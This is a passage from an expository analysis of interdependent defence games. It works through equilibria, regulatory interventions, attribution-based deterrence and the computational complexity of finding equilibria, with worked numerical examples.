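The equilibrium is unique for nearly all values of the costs and losses, but one exception is a tie at the margin. Suppose site 3 also stood to lose 100, with security again costing 20. Sites 2 and 3 would then both have a net gain of 30 and a threshold of 0.4. The attacker would strike site 1 with probability 0.4 and could split the remaining 0.6 between sites 2 and 3 in any way that gave neither more than 0.4. The investment probabilities would be the same in all these equilibria, since neither site 2 nor site 3 would invest.

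Another exception is when the thresholds add up to exactly 1, which happens in the original example when security costs about 15.4. The attacker's payoff can then be anything between 0 and 20, and the investment probabilities can lie anywhere on the line between those in the first row of the table and those in the second.

There can be more than one equilibrium even when the sum is above 1 and the net gains all differ, contrary to what Chan and colleagues state, because the running total can hit exactly 1 partway down the list. If security costs 25, sites 1 and 2 have thresholds of 0.5 each, which leaves no probability of an attack on site 3. The attacker's payoff can then be anything between 20 (the net gain from site 3) and 30 (the net gain from site 2). At a payoff of 25, for example, site 1 invests with probability 0.48 and site 2 with probability 0.1. Both are then worth 25 to the attacker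 and site 3 only 20, so nobody gains by changing. The sorting algorithm returns only the equilibrium in which the payoff is 30. In their proof, Chan and colleagues show that some site does not invest, then assume that it is one of the attacker's targets, but here that site is site 3, which the attacker never strikes. Any small change in costs removes the extra equilibria, so they have little practical importance, but the claim to find all equilibria needs this exception.

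### Children and investment

When security costs 10, site 1 invests with probability 0.77 and site 2 with probability 0.6, although they have the same possible loss, the same cost of security and the same risk from a direct strike. The difference comes from site 1's children. Every site that invests does so with probability 1 − (v + C⁰_i)/L̄_i, where v is the same for every such site and L̄_i includes the losses of i's children. A site is therefore more likely to invest if it has more children, or children with larger possible losses.

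Suppose the sites differ only in their number of children, and each child adds a transfer probability of 0.1. With p̂ = 0.5, L = 100, C⁰ = 20 and v = 0, a site invests with probability 0.6 if it has no children, 0.67 if it has one and 0.8 if it has five. Going from one child to five therefore reduces the probability of not investing from 0.33 to 0.2. *Interdependent Defense Games with Applications to Internet Security* describes this probability as inversely proportional to the number of children, which would reduce it to about 0.07. The actual reduction is smaller because L̄_i also includes the site's own expected loss.

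Whether the number of children matters depends on what is spreading. With a computer virus, each extra child adds to the expected damage. With a bomb, an airline's partners share a fixed transfer risk, so adding more partners of the same kind leaves L̄_i unchanged. The model's limit on the probabilities also restricts the number of children. For example, with p̂ = 0.5 and a probability of 0.1 for each child, a site can have at most five children.

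A site's parents have no effect on its investment. In the example, site 2 would invest with the same probability if site 1 had no link to it, as long as v stayed the same.

### Is this cooperation?

Sites whose failure would do more harm to others invest more, even though no site's costs include its children's losses. Chan and colleagues found this paradoxical and "kind of reassuring". They wrote that the attacker's presence leads to an implicit form of "cooperation", in which sites indirectly take care of their children.

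The pattern comes from the attacker's interests. When security costs 10, site 1's expected cost is 10 whether or not it invests. If it always invested, it would spare its children all their transfer losses, 1.67 in total, at no extra cost to itself. So if site 1 gave those losses even a little weight, it would strictly prefer to invest. It invests with probability 0.77 because the attacker is indifferent at that probability.

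In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, changing one player's payoffs often changes only the other player's strategy. Rasmusen (1996) gives a tennis example in *An Answer for the Self-test on Mixed Strategies*, in which a receiver guesses whether the serve will come to the forehand or the backhand. If the receiver's payoff from correctly guessing forehand is multiplied by ten, the receiver still guesses forehand 40% of the time, but the server serves to the forehand 6% of the time instead of 40%.

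One can run the same test on the three sites by separating a site's loss from the attacker's gain, which the model treats as equal. Suppose insurance covers half of site 1's loss, but the attacker still counts the full 100. Site 1's threshold doubles to 0.4 and the attacker strikes it twice as often, but it still invests with probability 0.77. Suppose instead that the attacker stops caring about damage to site 1's children. Site 1's probability of investing then falls to 0.6, the same as site 2's, even though the children are as exposed as before and site 1's own costs have not changed.

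Weissing and Ostrom (1991), responding to the political scientist George Tsebelis, pointed out that a player's own payoffs affect its behaviour in a mixed equilibrium in some cases but not in others. In the three-site game, a site's own payoffs matter when they change which site is marginal. If security costs site 1 anything up to 27.5 and the others 10, site 1 invests with probability 0.77. If site 1's cost is 30, the thresholds add up to 1.05 and site 3 becomes the marginal site. Site 1's probability of investing then falls to 0.53. The probabilities for sites 2 and 3 also fall, to 0.2 and 0, although their own costs have not changed.

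The game of Bloch and colleagues suggests that this kind of equilibrium does not require indifferent sites to choose exactly the right probabilities. In their game, each site chooses a probability x of intercepting an attack and pays x²/2 for it, so extra protection becomes steadily more expensive and each site has a single best choice. A site that the attacker reaches directly still ends up with x = 1 − U/b, where b is the site's value to the attacker and U is the attacker's expected payoff. This is the formula of the three-site game with no cost of attacking, and in both games it comes from the attacker's indifference between targets. The attack probabilities adjust until each site's best choice is the one the formula requires. Bloch and colleagues add that the same result follows if each site either buys security or doesn't, at a cost that varies at random. Each site knows its own cost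 and has a definite preference, but an outsider would see it invest with some probability.

Suppose the three sites cooperated to minimise their total costs, while still choosing at the same time as the attacker. Protecting site i would then be worthwhile if it saved the whole group more than C_i, so its threshold would be C_i/L̄_i instead of C_i/(p̂_iL_i). Only site 1 has children, so only its threshold would change, falling from 0.2 to 0.12 when security costs 10. The investment probabilities would stay at 0.77, 0.6 and 0.5 because they depend on the attacker's payoffs, so one could not tell from them whether the sites were cooperating. But the attacker would strike site 1 less often, which would reduce the sites' total expected cost from 31.7 to 30.

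At a cost of 16, cooperation could sometimes deter the attacker. The selfish thresholds add up to 1.04, so an attack is certain and the sites invest with probabilities 0.53, 0.2 and 0. The cooperative thresholds add up to 0.91, so the attacker would hold back 9% of the time. Cooperating sites would invest with probabilities 0.77, 0.6 and 0.5. The attacker's expected payoff would fall from 20 to zero, and the sites' total expected cost would fall from 51.8 to 48.

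In the published 2023 version of their paper, Bloch and colleagues make a similar comparison for sites arranged in a line, with the attacker at one end. If one agency defends the whole line, the attacker is worse off and every site except the first is better off than when each site defends itself. The first site may gain or lose, because its security also protects all the sites behind it, and it may need a subsidy to agree to take part.

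## What it would take to deter the attacker

Under full deterrence, the attacker's best choice is to strike no site, so the probability of no attack, y₀, is 1. Under partial deterrence, y₀ is between 0 and 1. A government or industry association with limited powers would want to know the smallest intervention that achieves either.

### Why the sites cannot do it alone

*Interdependent Defense Games with Applications to Internet Security* proves that y₀ is below 1 in every equilibrium when α is 1. If sites faced no risk, they would stop paying for security, and the attacker would then gain by striking them. The same argument rules out a pure equilibrium without an attack, and it applies equally when α is below 1.

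Full deterrence requires every site to invest at least some of the time, since a single site that never invests gives the attacker a profitable target. With α = 1, striking site i gains the attacker nothing when

x_i ≥ 1 − C⁰_i/L̄_i.

In the three-site example, where each strike costs the attacker 20, these minimum levels are 0.77, 0.6 and 0.5. When security costs 10, the sites invest with these same probabilities in equilibrium, yet the attacker still strikes with probability 0.65. At these levels the attacker neither gains nor loses by striking, and the sites would stop paying for security if the risk of attack went away.

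A regulator could change this by requiring each site to invest with a probability slightly above its minimum level (by screening a random 77% of bags, for example). The attacker would then lose money on any strike and would stay away. The sites would pay about 18.7 in total for security, compared with a total expected cost of 31.7 in equilibrium, and all three would be better off. But each would do better still by dropping its own security while the others kept theirs, so someone would have to enforce the requirement.

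Chan and colleagues do not work out the effects of interventions like this one. The results here on minimum standards, subsidies, mandates and attack costs are new, unpublished calculations derived from their equilibrium formulas for α = 1.

Expected damage helps compare the options. The attacker's expected payoff, v, is the expected damage minus the expected cost of striking, so the expected damage is v + Σ_i y_iC⁰_i. Under partial deterrence, v is zero and the attacker strikes each site with a probability equal to that site's investment threshold, so the expected damage is Σ_i Δ̂_iC⁰_i. With security at 10, this is 0.65 × 20 = 13.

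### Subsidies

If a government pays part of the cost of security, C_i falls and site i's threshold, C_i/(p̂_iL_i), falls in proportion. When the thresholds already add up to less than 1, y₀ is 1 minus their sum, so it rises by as much as the sum falls. But the sites do not invest more, because their investment probabilities depend only on the attacker's costs and gains.

Suppose a subsidy halves the price of security from 10 to 5 for all three sites. The probability of no attack, y₀, then rises from 0.35 to 0.675 and the expected damage falls from 13 to 6.5, while the sites still invest with probabilities 0.77, 0.6 and 0.5. If the attacker kept striking a site as often as before, the site would always invest at the lower price, and the attacker would lose by striking it. The risk of attack must therefore be lower in equilibrium. The government pays 9.3 on average, but the sites would otherwise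 have spent this money, so the sites and the government together are better off by the 6.5 of damage avoided.

When the thresholds add up to more than 1, a small subsidy may do nothing useful. If security costs 20 and the government pays 4 of it, the thresholds still add up to 1.04. The attacker still always strikes and the expected damage stays at 40. The only change is that the attacker strikes site 3 more often and the other two less often. If the government pays 5, the thresholds add up to 0.975. The probability of no attack is then only 0.025, but the sites' investment probabilities jump from 0.53, 0.2 and 0 to 0.77, 0.6 and 0.5. As a result, the attacker's payoff falls from 20 to zero and the expected damage falls to 19.5.

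Here the subsidy halves the damage, but it raises spending on security, including the government's share, from 14.7 to 37.3. The total of spending and damage rises slightly, from 54.7 to 56.8.

The cheapest site to subsidise is often the one with the least to lose. Each unit of subsidy at site i raises y₀ by 1/(p̂_iL_i), which is largest where the expected direct loss is smallest. The government also pays only when the site invests, and a site with small losses and no children invests least often. If security costs 20, the government could bring the sum of the thresholds below 1 by subsidising only one site, but it would have to offer just over 12 at site 3 or just over 15 at site 1. Site 3 would invest half the time and site 1 77% of the time, so the average payments would be about 6 and 11.5.

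No subsidy short of the full price achieves full deterrence, because any positive price leaves the site with a positive threshold.

### Mandates

A mandate forces a set S of sites to invest all the time. When α is 1, this effectively removes them from the game. The attacker never strikes a site that is certain to have security, and the mandate does not change the value of striking any other site, because security at a child does not stop transferred attacks. The attacker and the remaining sites are left with a smaller game of the same kind. Once the remaining thresholds add up to less than 1,

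y₀ = 1 − Σ_{i∉S} Δ̂_i.

A regulator who wants to reach a given y₀ with as few mandates as possible should therefore start with the site that has the highest threshold and work down. The problem is harder if some mandates cost more than others. Suppose the regulator needs to remove at least 0.6 from the sum of the thresholds and can choose among three sites. Site A has a threshold of 0.4 and costs 3 to cover, while sites B and C each have a threshold of 0.3 and cost 2.5. Site A removes the most per unit of cost, but the regulator would then need a second site, bringing the total to 5.5, whereas B and C together cost 5. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items with different weights and values to meet a limit. No known method solves every large instance quickly, though good approximations are easy to compute.

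In the three-site example with security at 20, a mandate on any one site brings the sum below 1. The table compares two such mandates with rules that cover all three sites.

| Intervention | No-attack probability | Attacker's payoff | Expected damage | Spending on security | Sites' total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 40 | 14.7 | 54.7 |
| Site 1 must always invest | 0.1 | 0 | 18 | 42 | 60 |
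| Site 3 must always invest | 0.2 | 0 | 16 | 47.3 | 63.3 |
| All sites must always invest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Minimum standards just above 0.77, 0.6 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 37.3 | 37.3 |

A mandate on site 1 alone more than halves the expected damage, but it raises the sites' total cost, partly because it moves attacks elsewhere. Site 3's risk of a direct strike rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and its expected cost from about 11 to 20. The mandate on site 3 deters more attacks, because site 3 has the highest threshold, but it costs the sites even more. The minimum standards cost least, because they stop all attacks without requiring any site to invest more than it needs to.

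Starting with the highest threshold can also be a mistake if the regulator may have to stop early. When security costs 30, the thresholds are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.75, and it takes two mandates to bring the sum below 1. A regulator following the rule would start with site 3, but the attacker was not striking site 3, so a mandate there alone would cost 30 and change nothing else. A mandate on site 1 alone would reduce the attacker's payoff from 30 to 20 and the expected damage from 50 to 40.

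In a large network, even the smallest set of mandates can cover nearly every site. With 1,000 identical sites and a threshold of 0.05 each, at most 19 can stay outside the mandate if their thresholds are to add up to less than 1. The regulator would have to cover the other 981 to achieve a 0.05 probability of no attack. Full deterrence would require covering all 1,000, since a site outside the mandate would stop investing once the attacks stopped.

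### Tipping, and why it fails here

A few mandates can do far more when the danger comes from chance. In the two-airline baggage game where screening costs 185, forcing A to screen leads B to screen too. Heal and Kunreuther called a group of sites a critical coalition if investment by its members would lead everyone else to invest. They were interested in the smallest such group, which in this game has one member.

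Kearns and Ortiz looked for this effect in their simulation of airline security. They used 35,362 flight reservations made on 26 August 2002, involving 122 carriers. They made the transfer risk from one carrier to another proportional to the number of passengers who changed from the first to the second, and assumed that a bomb would cost a carrier about 110 times as much as full investment in security. Each simulated carrier started at a random level of investment and then adjusted it in small steps to reduce its expected cost.

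Most of the smaller carriers soon moved to full investment, but the 13 largest moved to no investment because they were so likely to receive dangerous bags from other carriers. Kearns and Ortiz then held the three largest at full investment, and all the others ended up there too, whatever their starting levels. Some moved only after others had. The fifth-largest carrier, for example, settled at no investment for a while and changed course once several larger and smaller carriers had. Kearns and Ortiz describe the three as one of perhaps many tipping sets.

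The result depends on the assumed size of the risks. With a direct risk of 0.01 and an investment cost equal to 0.009 of the possible loss, each carrier's investment threshold is 0.9, so a carrier refuses to invest only if its total transfer risk is above 0.1, ten times its direct risk. The reservations give no evidence that the danger from transferred bags is anywhere near that large. The simulation shows that a few carriers can tip the rest into investing in a realistic network, but it is weak evidence that three subsidies would have been enough in 2002.

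Tipping can occur only if some sites are followers, meaning that they gain more from security when their neighbours have it too. The single-attack game has no followers, so requiring one site to invest never makes another more willing to invest, as long as the attacker's strategy stays the same.

A mandate can still lead other sites to invest more by diverting attacks to them. With security at 20, a mandate on site 1 raises site 2's probability of investing from 0.2 to 0.6, and site 3's from 0 to 0.5. With security at 10, the same mandate raises y₀ from 0.35 to 0.55 and leaves the other two sites' investment unchanged. The other two sites do not invest fully in either case. If they did, the attacker would give up, and they would no longer have a reason to pay. Chance events do not stop when every site invests, so universal investment can last in the baggage game once it has started.

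### Influential sites

Tipping sets are one way to make precise the idea that some members of a network matter more than others. Irfan and Ortiz (2013) proposed a more general way in *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks*. They wanted to know whether "targeted, minimal interventions" could achieve goals such as reducing smoking. In their model, each person chooses between two behaviours depending on whether the total influence of other people is above or below a personal threshold. Influence can be negative, so that one person's choice pushes another towards the opposite choice.

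Irfan and Ortiz start with a desired outcome, which must be a pure equilibrium. A set of people can bring it about if fixing their choices to match that outcome leaves no other pure equilibrium possible. The most influential set is the one the analyst prefers among those that pass this test, usually the smallest. In their illustration, six people in a network each want to do what most of their neighbours do, and the goal is for everyone to choose a given behaviour. Fixing the choices of persons 1 and 6 is enough, although both are at the edge of the network, whereas fixing those of persons 1, 2 and 3 leaves two equilibria.

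This definition can apply to the sites in an interdependent defence game if the attacker's strategy is fixed. *Interdependent Defense Games with Applications to Internet Security* notes that the game left among the sites (the sites-game) is then equivalent to one of Irfan and Ortiz's influence games. It lists how hard it is to find the influential sites as an open problem.

In the sites-game with α = 1, each site considers only its own risk of a direct strike, so no site influences any other. A set of sites that forces a particular outcome must include every site that is indifferent between investing and not investing. Under partial deterrence, all sites are indifferent, so the set must include all of them. When α is below 1, a site can influence its children, but its investment makes them less willing to invest.

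The definition does not work for full deterrence, because it requires the desired outcome to be an equilibrium and full deterrence is not one. Irfan and Ortiz require this because they want everyone in the final outcome, including those chosen to start it, to be content with their own behaviour. They criticise models of spreading behaviour in which the first adopters may end up wishing they had not adopted. Sites under a mandate are in that position, since the attacker never strikes them directly, and when α is 1 they would therefore stop investing as soon as the regulator allowed it. So a mandate against a deliberate attacker has to be permanent, whereas a tipping set in the baggage game needs help only at the start.

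Choosing the right sites also requires estimating each one's threshold. In a Stony Brook University doctoral thesis, Chan (2015) used machine learning to estimate the parameters and network structure of the chance version of the game from US vaccination data. Deliberate attacks are probably too rare for the same method to work.

### Making attacks more expensive

Governments can also act on the attacker directly, by making attacks harder to prepare or more dangerous to carry out, which raises C⁰ in the model. When the thresholds add up to less than 1, a higher C⁰ at first has no effect on how often the attacker strikes, since the attack probabilities depend only on the sites' thresholds. But it reduces the sites' investment probabilities, 1 − C⁰_i/L̄_i, because less security is now enough to make a strike worth nothing to the attacker, and in equilibrium the sites provide only that much.

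The table shows what happens in the three-site example as the cost of a strike rises, with security at 10.

| Attacker's cost of a strike | No-attack probability | Investment probabilities (sites 1, 2, 3) | Expected damage | Sites' total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.77, 0.6, 0.5 | 13 | 31.7 |
| 30 | 0.35 | 0.65, 0.4, 0.25 | 19.5 | 32.5 |
| 39 | 0.35 | 0.55, 0.22, 0.03 | 25.4 | 33.3 |
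| 45 | 0.6 | 0.48, 0.1, 0 | 18 | 23.8 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 0.3, 0, 0 | 12 | 15 |
| 90 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the cost of a strike from 20 to 30 increases the expected damage by half. The sites save almost as much on security as they lose in extra damage, so their total cost rises by less than 1. This increase comes from transfers, since site 1 now invests less and passes on more attacks.

Site 3 is no longer worth striking once a strike costs more than 40, which is the expected damage from striking it when it is unprotected. y₀ then rises by the whole of site 3's threshold. Site 2 stops being worth striking when the cost passes 50, and site 1 when it passes 86. Above 86, the attacker is fully deterred and nobody needs any security. The theorem that y₀ is always below 1 does not apply here, because it assumes that every unprotected site is worth striking.

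When security costs 20, raising the cost of a strike from 20 to 30 lowers the attacker's payoff from 20 to 10 but does not change the sites' investment or the expected damage. Site 3 does not invest, so a strike there still does damage of 40, and the other targets must remain worth as much to the attacker. Once a strike costs more than 40, the attacker ignores site 3, and y₀ rises from 0 to 0.2.

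These results suggest that making a few targets not worth striking is better than making every target slightly more expensive to strike. They depend on the sites cutting back on security as soon as attacks become more expensive, which real organisations may be slow to do. Until they did, the attacker would gain less from every strike and might hold back.

### Retaliation when the attacker is hard to identify

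An attacker also has to weigh the risk of retaliation, which depends on whether the victim can work out who attacked. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) analyses this problem with cyberwarfare in mind. Its game has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack took place and who was responsible, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

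The defender can miss an attack, see one that did not happen, or blame the wrong attacker. Investigators made the third mistake in 1998, when they first blamed Iraq for a series of intrusions into US military networks. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where it found only a room of servers that had relayed the attacks. The culprits were two teenagers in San Francisco and one in Israel.

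Deterrence depends on how much an attack raises the attacker's risk of retaliation. Suppose the defender would retaliate against a country 60% of the time after that country attacked, and 10% of the time when it had done nothing. Attacking adds 50 percentage points to the risk, so the country attacks if its gain is more than half the harm it would suffer from retaliation. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence, because the country risks punishment even when it holds back. The defender retaliates against a suspect only if the benefit of punishing the guilty party outweighs the risk that the suspect is innocent.

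The defender has to decide which suspect attacked, so each attacker's risk of retaliation depends on how the others behave. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after detecting an attack and suspects the others less. The others then face less retaliation and attack more often. Baliga and colleagues describe them as hiding behind the more aggressive one. US authorities say Russian military intelligence did something similar at the 2018 Winter Olympics, when it used North Korean internet addresses for a cyberattack. In the terms of an interdependent defence game, C⁰ for one attacker would fall whenever another became more active.

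Better attribution does not always improve deterrence. Baliga and colleagues found that deterrence improves when the defender has fewer false alarms, or when it misses an attack it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party. But deterrence can weaken when the defender detects more attacks whose source is especially hard to identify, because these make it less sure of its conclusions in other cases.

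Deterrence can also suffer if the defender seeks too much certainty. Suppose it retaliates whenever it is at least 70% sure of a suspect's guilt, and a particular signal makes it 80% sure, so it always retaliates after that signal. A further forensic test then raises its confidence to 95% in some of these cases and lowers it to 60% in the others, where it no longer retaliates. This protects innocent suspects, but it also makes attacking safer, because about a third of the guilty parties previously punished would now escape if the attackers' behaviour stayed the same.

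A defender may not always be better off with fewer attacks. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) describe a result they call "anti-deterrence", in which a defender that might retaliate in error gains from a higher probability of attack. When attacks are more common, the defender is less often punished for retaliating wrongly. It can also use its own signals to draw attacks when its defences and its ability to retaliate are strong.

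In the model of Baliga and colleagues, as in the three-site example, the ability to commit in advance strengthens deterrence. If the defender can bind itself to a plan of retaliation, every attacker attacks less often. As attacks become rarer, though, a weak signal is more likely to be a mistake, so the defender may do better to promise less retaliation after it. Baliga and colleagues also argue that the extra retaliation should fall on the attackers who are easiest to deter, those whose attacks are easy to trace and who respond most to the risk of punishment. They therefore criticise the US Department of Defense's 2018 cyber strategy for concentrating on China and Russia, the most aggressive and capable adversaries.

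Their model does not include sites that choose how much to spend on security. In the three-site example, a moderate rise in the cost of attacking leads the sites to cut their security and leaves the attack probabilities unchanged. If the same thing happened in a network protected by threats of retaliation, better attribution could raise the attacker's expected penalty and still leave the sites with more damage than before.

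## Why the general game is hard to solve

When α is below 1, a site's security also stops some transferred attacks, and the star structure no longer holds. The investment rule then includes the transfer term that disappears when α is 1, so a site's best choice depends on how likely each parent is to invest. The attacker's choice is also more complicated, because security at a child reduces the damage from striking its parent.

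The sorting algorithm needs to know in advance the cap on each site's attack probability and the attacker's net gain from striking the site when it is unprotected. When α is below 1, the cap depends on how much the site's parents invest, and the net gain depends on how much its children invest. These investments are part of the equilibrium, so the algorithm cannot sort the sites without already knowing the equilibrium it is meant to find.

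Some small games are still easy to solve. In the three-site example, site 1 can pass an attack to sites 2 and 3, with security costing 10 and α now 0.5. Sites 2 and 3 have no children, so they still invest with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. Their security reduces the expected damage from striking site 1 from 86 to 76, so site 1 invests with probability 1 − 20/76, or 0.74, instead of 0.77. Site 1 has no parents, so the attacker still strikes it with probability 0.2. The attack probabilities at sites 2 and 3 fall slightly, to 0.19 and 0.24, because security there now also stops some transfers.

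This calculation works from the children up to find the investment probabilities and from the parent down to find the attack probabilities. If the links form a loop, there is no site to start from. Even without loops, the calculation requires knowing which sites randomise.

### The two-step search

*Interdependent Defense Games with Applications to Internet Security* describes a natural way to search for an equilibrium. One fixes the attacker's strategy, finds the equilibria of the resulting game among the sites (the sites-game), and checks whether the attacker would have no reason to change its strategy in any of them. If there is no such equilibrium, one tries another attack strategy.

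The two airlines from earlier (p̂ = 0.6, q̂ = 0.3, L = 1,000, C⁰ = 100 and α = 0.5) show why it matters to find every equilibrium of the sites-game. Let security cost 240, and suppose the attacker strikes each airline with probability 0.387 and otherwise strikes nobody. Security then saves an airline about 291 if the other has not invested and 232 if it has. Each airline wants to invest only if the other does not, so the sites-game has three equilibria:

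- only A invests;
- only B invests;
- each invests with probability 0.87.

If only A invests, striking B is worth 650 to the attacker, so the attacker would always strike B. Likewise, it would always strike A if only B invests. When each airline invests with probability 0.87, striking either is worth nothing, so the attacker is willing to randomise. This is the only equilibrium of the full game. A search that found only one of the other two cases, in which a single airline invests, would wrongly reject the correct attack strategy.

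The number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of sites. With 20 separate pairs of airlines like this one, and the attack probabilities and cost of security scaled down to fit, the sites-game has 3²⁰ equilibria, or about 3.5 billion.

### NP-complete problems

Even with a long list of equilibria, the search could be fast, since a clever method might avoid going through the list. Chan and colleagues used the theory of NP-completeness to argue that no such method exists.

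Computer scientists usually count a method as efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient method can confirm a yes answer when given a solution. For example, checking a completed grid for a large Sudoku puzzle is easy, but finding one may be hard. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that an efficient method for any of them would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

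Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, which would mean that P and NP are different. The question was still open in late November 2026 (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). That month, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and raised it slightly after they proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Because the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, we can't assume that NP-complete problems take exponential time, even if they can't be solved in polynomial time.

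### Completing a partial equilibrium

The proof centres on the pure-Nash-extension problem, which Kearns and Ortiz introduced for the chance version of the game. Given the choices of some sites, either "invest" or "not invest", the problem is to decide whether the remaining sites have choices that make the whole set a pure equilibrium. Anyone who could efficiently compute all the equilibria could also answer this question, so computing them all is at least as hard. Kearns and Ortiz found that the extension problem is NP-complete even if each site can pass danger to at most three others, always with the same probability.

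Chan and colleagues proved a similar result for the sites-game by reduction, translating every instance of a problem already known to be NP-complete into an instance of the new problem. An efficient method for the new problem would therefore solve the old one too.

The old problem, Monotone 1-in-3-SAT, involves a set of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each naming three variables. The task is to decide whether the variables can be set so that every clause contains exactly one true variable. Suppose there are four variables and one clause for each of the four possible sets of three. Each variable appears in three clauses, so the true variables appear 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 times in total. A solution would need exactly four appearances, one per clause, so none exists. No quick method like this is known for long lists of clauses in general.

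The reduction creates one site for each variable and two for each clause. Each variable site can pass an attack to both sites of every clause that contains its variable. A variable site that invests represents "true". Variable sites have no parents, and the attacker strikes each with a probability equal to its investment threshold, so each is indifferent between investing and not investing and can take either value. The clause sites have no children. For every clause, the extension problem fixes one site at "not invest" and the other at "invest".

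This example has one clause and uses new numbers that fit the construction. The variable sites are F, G and H, and the clause sites are J, fixed at "not invest", and K, fixed at "invest". Every site has a possible loss of 1,000 and p̂ = 0.5. Security costs each variable site 100, so each has a threshold of 0.2, and the attacker strikes each with that probability. An attack passes from a variable site to J with probability 0.1 and to K with probability 0.1. The attacker strikes J and K directly with probability 0.02 each, and both have α = 0.5.

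Security saves J or K 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 in direct losses. For each variable site that has not invested, it saves J or K another 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 in transfer losses. Suppose security costs 35 for J and 25 for K.

| Variable sites that invest | Saving from security at J or K | Best choice for J (cost 35) | Best choice for K (cost 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Invest | Invest |
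| One | 30 | Not invest | Invest |
| Two | 20 | Not invest | Not invest |
| Three | 10 | Not invest | Not invest |

Not investing is a best response for J only if at least one variable site invests, and investing is a best response for K only if at most one does. These fixed choices are therefore part of a pure equilibrium if and only if exactly one of F, G and H invests, which is the condition for satisfying the clause.

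With many clauses, each pair of clause sites imposes this condition on its own three variable sites, so completing the equilibrium is equivalent to solving the original problem. A proposed completion is easy to check by comparing two costs at each site, so the extension problem is in NP and, given this reduction, NP-complete.

### What the theorem rules out

Unless P = NP, no efficient method can find all the equilibria of the sites-game for every network and every attack strategy. The first step of the two-step search requires all of these equilibria, so the search cannot be efficient in the worst case.

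The theorem does not show that finding one equilibrium of the sites-game is hard. In the reduction, finding one is trivial when the clause sites are free to choose, because any values for the variable sites give an equilibrium once each clause site makes its best response.

The reduction does not establish the stronger conclusion in Chan and colleagues' abstract, that there is unlikely to be an efficient way to determine whether a given attack strategy can be part of an equilibrium of the full game. This is because the attack strategy in the reduction is easy to reject. In the one-clause example, the attacker strikes nobody with probability 0.36 and strikes every site some of the time, so in equilibrium every target would have to be worth exactly zero to it. A site is worth more than zero if it never invests and less than zero if it always does, so every site would have to randomise. J and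 K would then both have to be indifferent between investing and not investing, which is impossible because security saves them the same amount but costs one 35 and the other 25.

The same argument shows that the attack strategy can't belong to an equilibrium in any game the reduction produces, as long as the attacker sometimes strikes nobody. The pure equilibria that are hard to find are therefore ones the attacker would never accept. A method that considered the attacker's incentives first, instead of last, could discard all of them without finding them. Deciding whether an attack strategy belongs to an equilibrium may still be hard in other games, but showing this would need a different proof.

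NP-completeness also concerns only the worst cases. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, points out that modern tools can solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems. The networks in the reduction are artificial, since the attacker has to strike each variable site with exactly the probability that makes the site indifferent.

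### Finding one equilibrium

An analyst usually needs to find one equilibrium of the full game, and Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists. Because the existence question always has the answer yes, the class PPAD suits this task better than NP-completeness does. PPAD contains the search problems that reduce to this one: given one end of a path in a network where every point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, find another end of a path. Another end must exist, but the network is described only by a rule for finding each point's neighbours and can have exponentially many points, so following the path may take far too long.

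Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete (as hard as any problem in the class PPAD) even in general two-player games. Even an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy, is PPAD-hard to find in general games on networks where each player has at most three neighbours. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that PPAD-complete problems cannot be solved efficiently.

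These results leave open how hard the single-attack game is, because a hard class of games can contain easy ones. The case α = 1 is easy, and an efficient approximation scheme exists for any α when the sites form a directed tree. For other networks with α below 1, no published result since 2017 appears to show either that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard or that an efficient method exists. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński found an efficient algorithm for the interception game of Bloch and colleagues, which shows that a network game with one attacker and many independent defenders need not be hard. But their method relies on the attacker travelling along a path, so it does not carry over directly to the single-attack game.

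For large networks, the practical question is about approximate equilibria, partly because an exact one may involve irrational probabilities, which a computer cannot write as fractions. In the two-airline example, the probability of 0.87 is a rounded value of the irrational number (21 − √249)/6.

### The same questions without an attacker

In 2014, Chan and Ortiz studied the chance version of the game with any value of α. The difficulty of finding an equilibrium depends on whether the sites are all followers, all free riders, or a mixture of the two. Followers become more willing to invest as other sites invest, while free riders become less willing.

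| Sites in the game | Pure equilibrium | Pure-Nash-extension problem | All equilibria when transfers are uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers only | Always exists; time proportional to n² to find one | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Free riders only | May not exist; Chan and Ortiz left the difficulty of deciding open | NP-complete | Polynomial time only for equilibria that fit a certain ordering |
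| Both | NP-complete to decide whether one exists | NP-complete | Polynomial time only for equilibria that fit a certain ordering |

If all sites are followers, we can find an equilibrium by starting with nobody investing and switching any site that would rather invest. Each switch makes the other sites more willing to invest, so no site ever wants to switch back, and the process ends after at most n switches. Yet the extension problem for the same games is NP-complete, so finding all the equilibria can be hard even when finding one is easy.

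The last column covers games in which each site is equally likely to pass danger to every other site. An obvious method is to try every way of dividing the n sites into those that invest, those that do not and those that randomise, which gives 3ⁿ combinations. If all the sites are followers, their thresholds and transfer risks determine the order in which they become willing to invest, so only a few of these combinations can be equilibria. Free riders need not have such an order. Chan and Ortiz assumed one for them and found only the equilibria that fit it.

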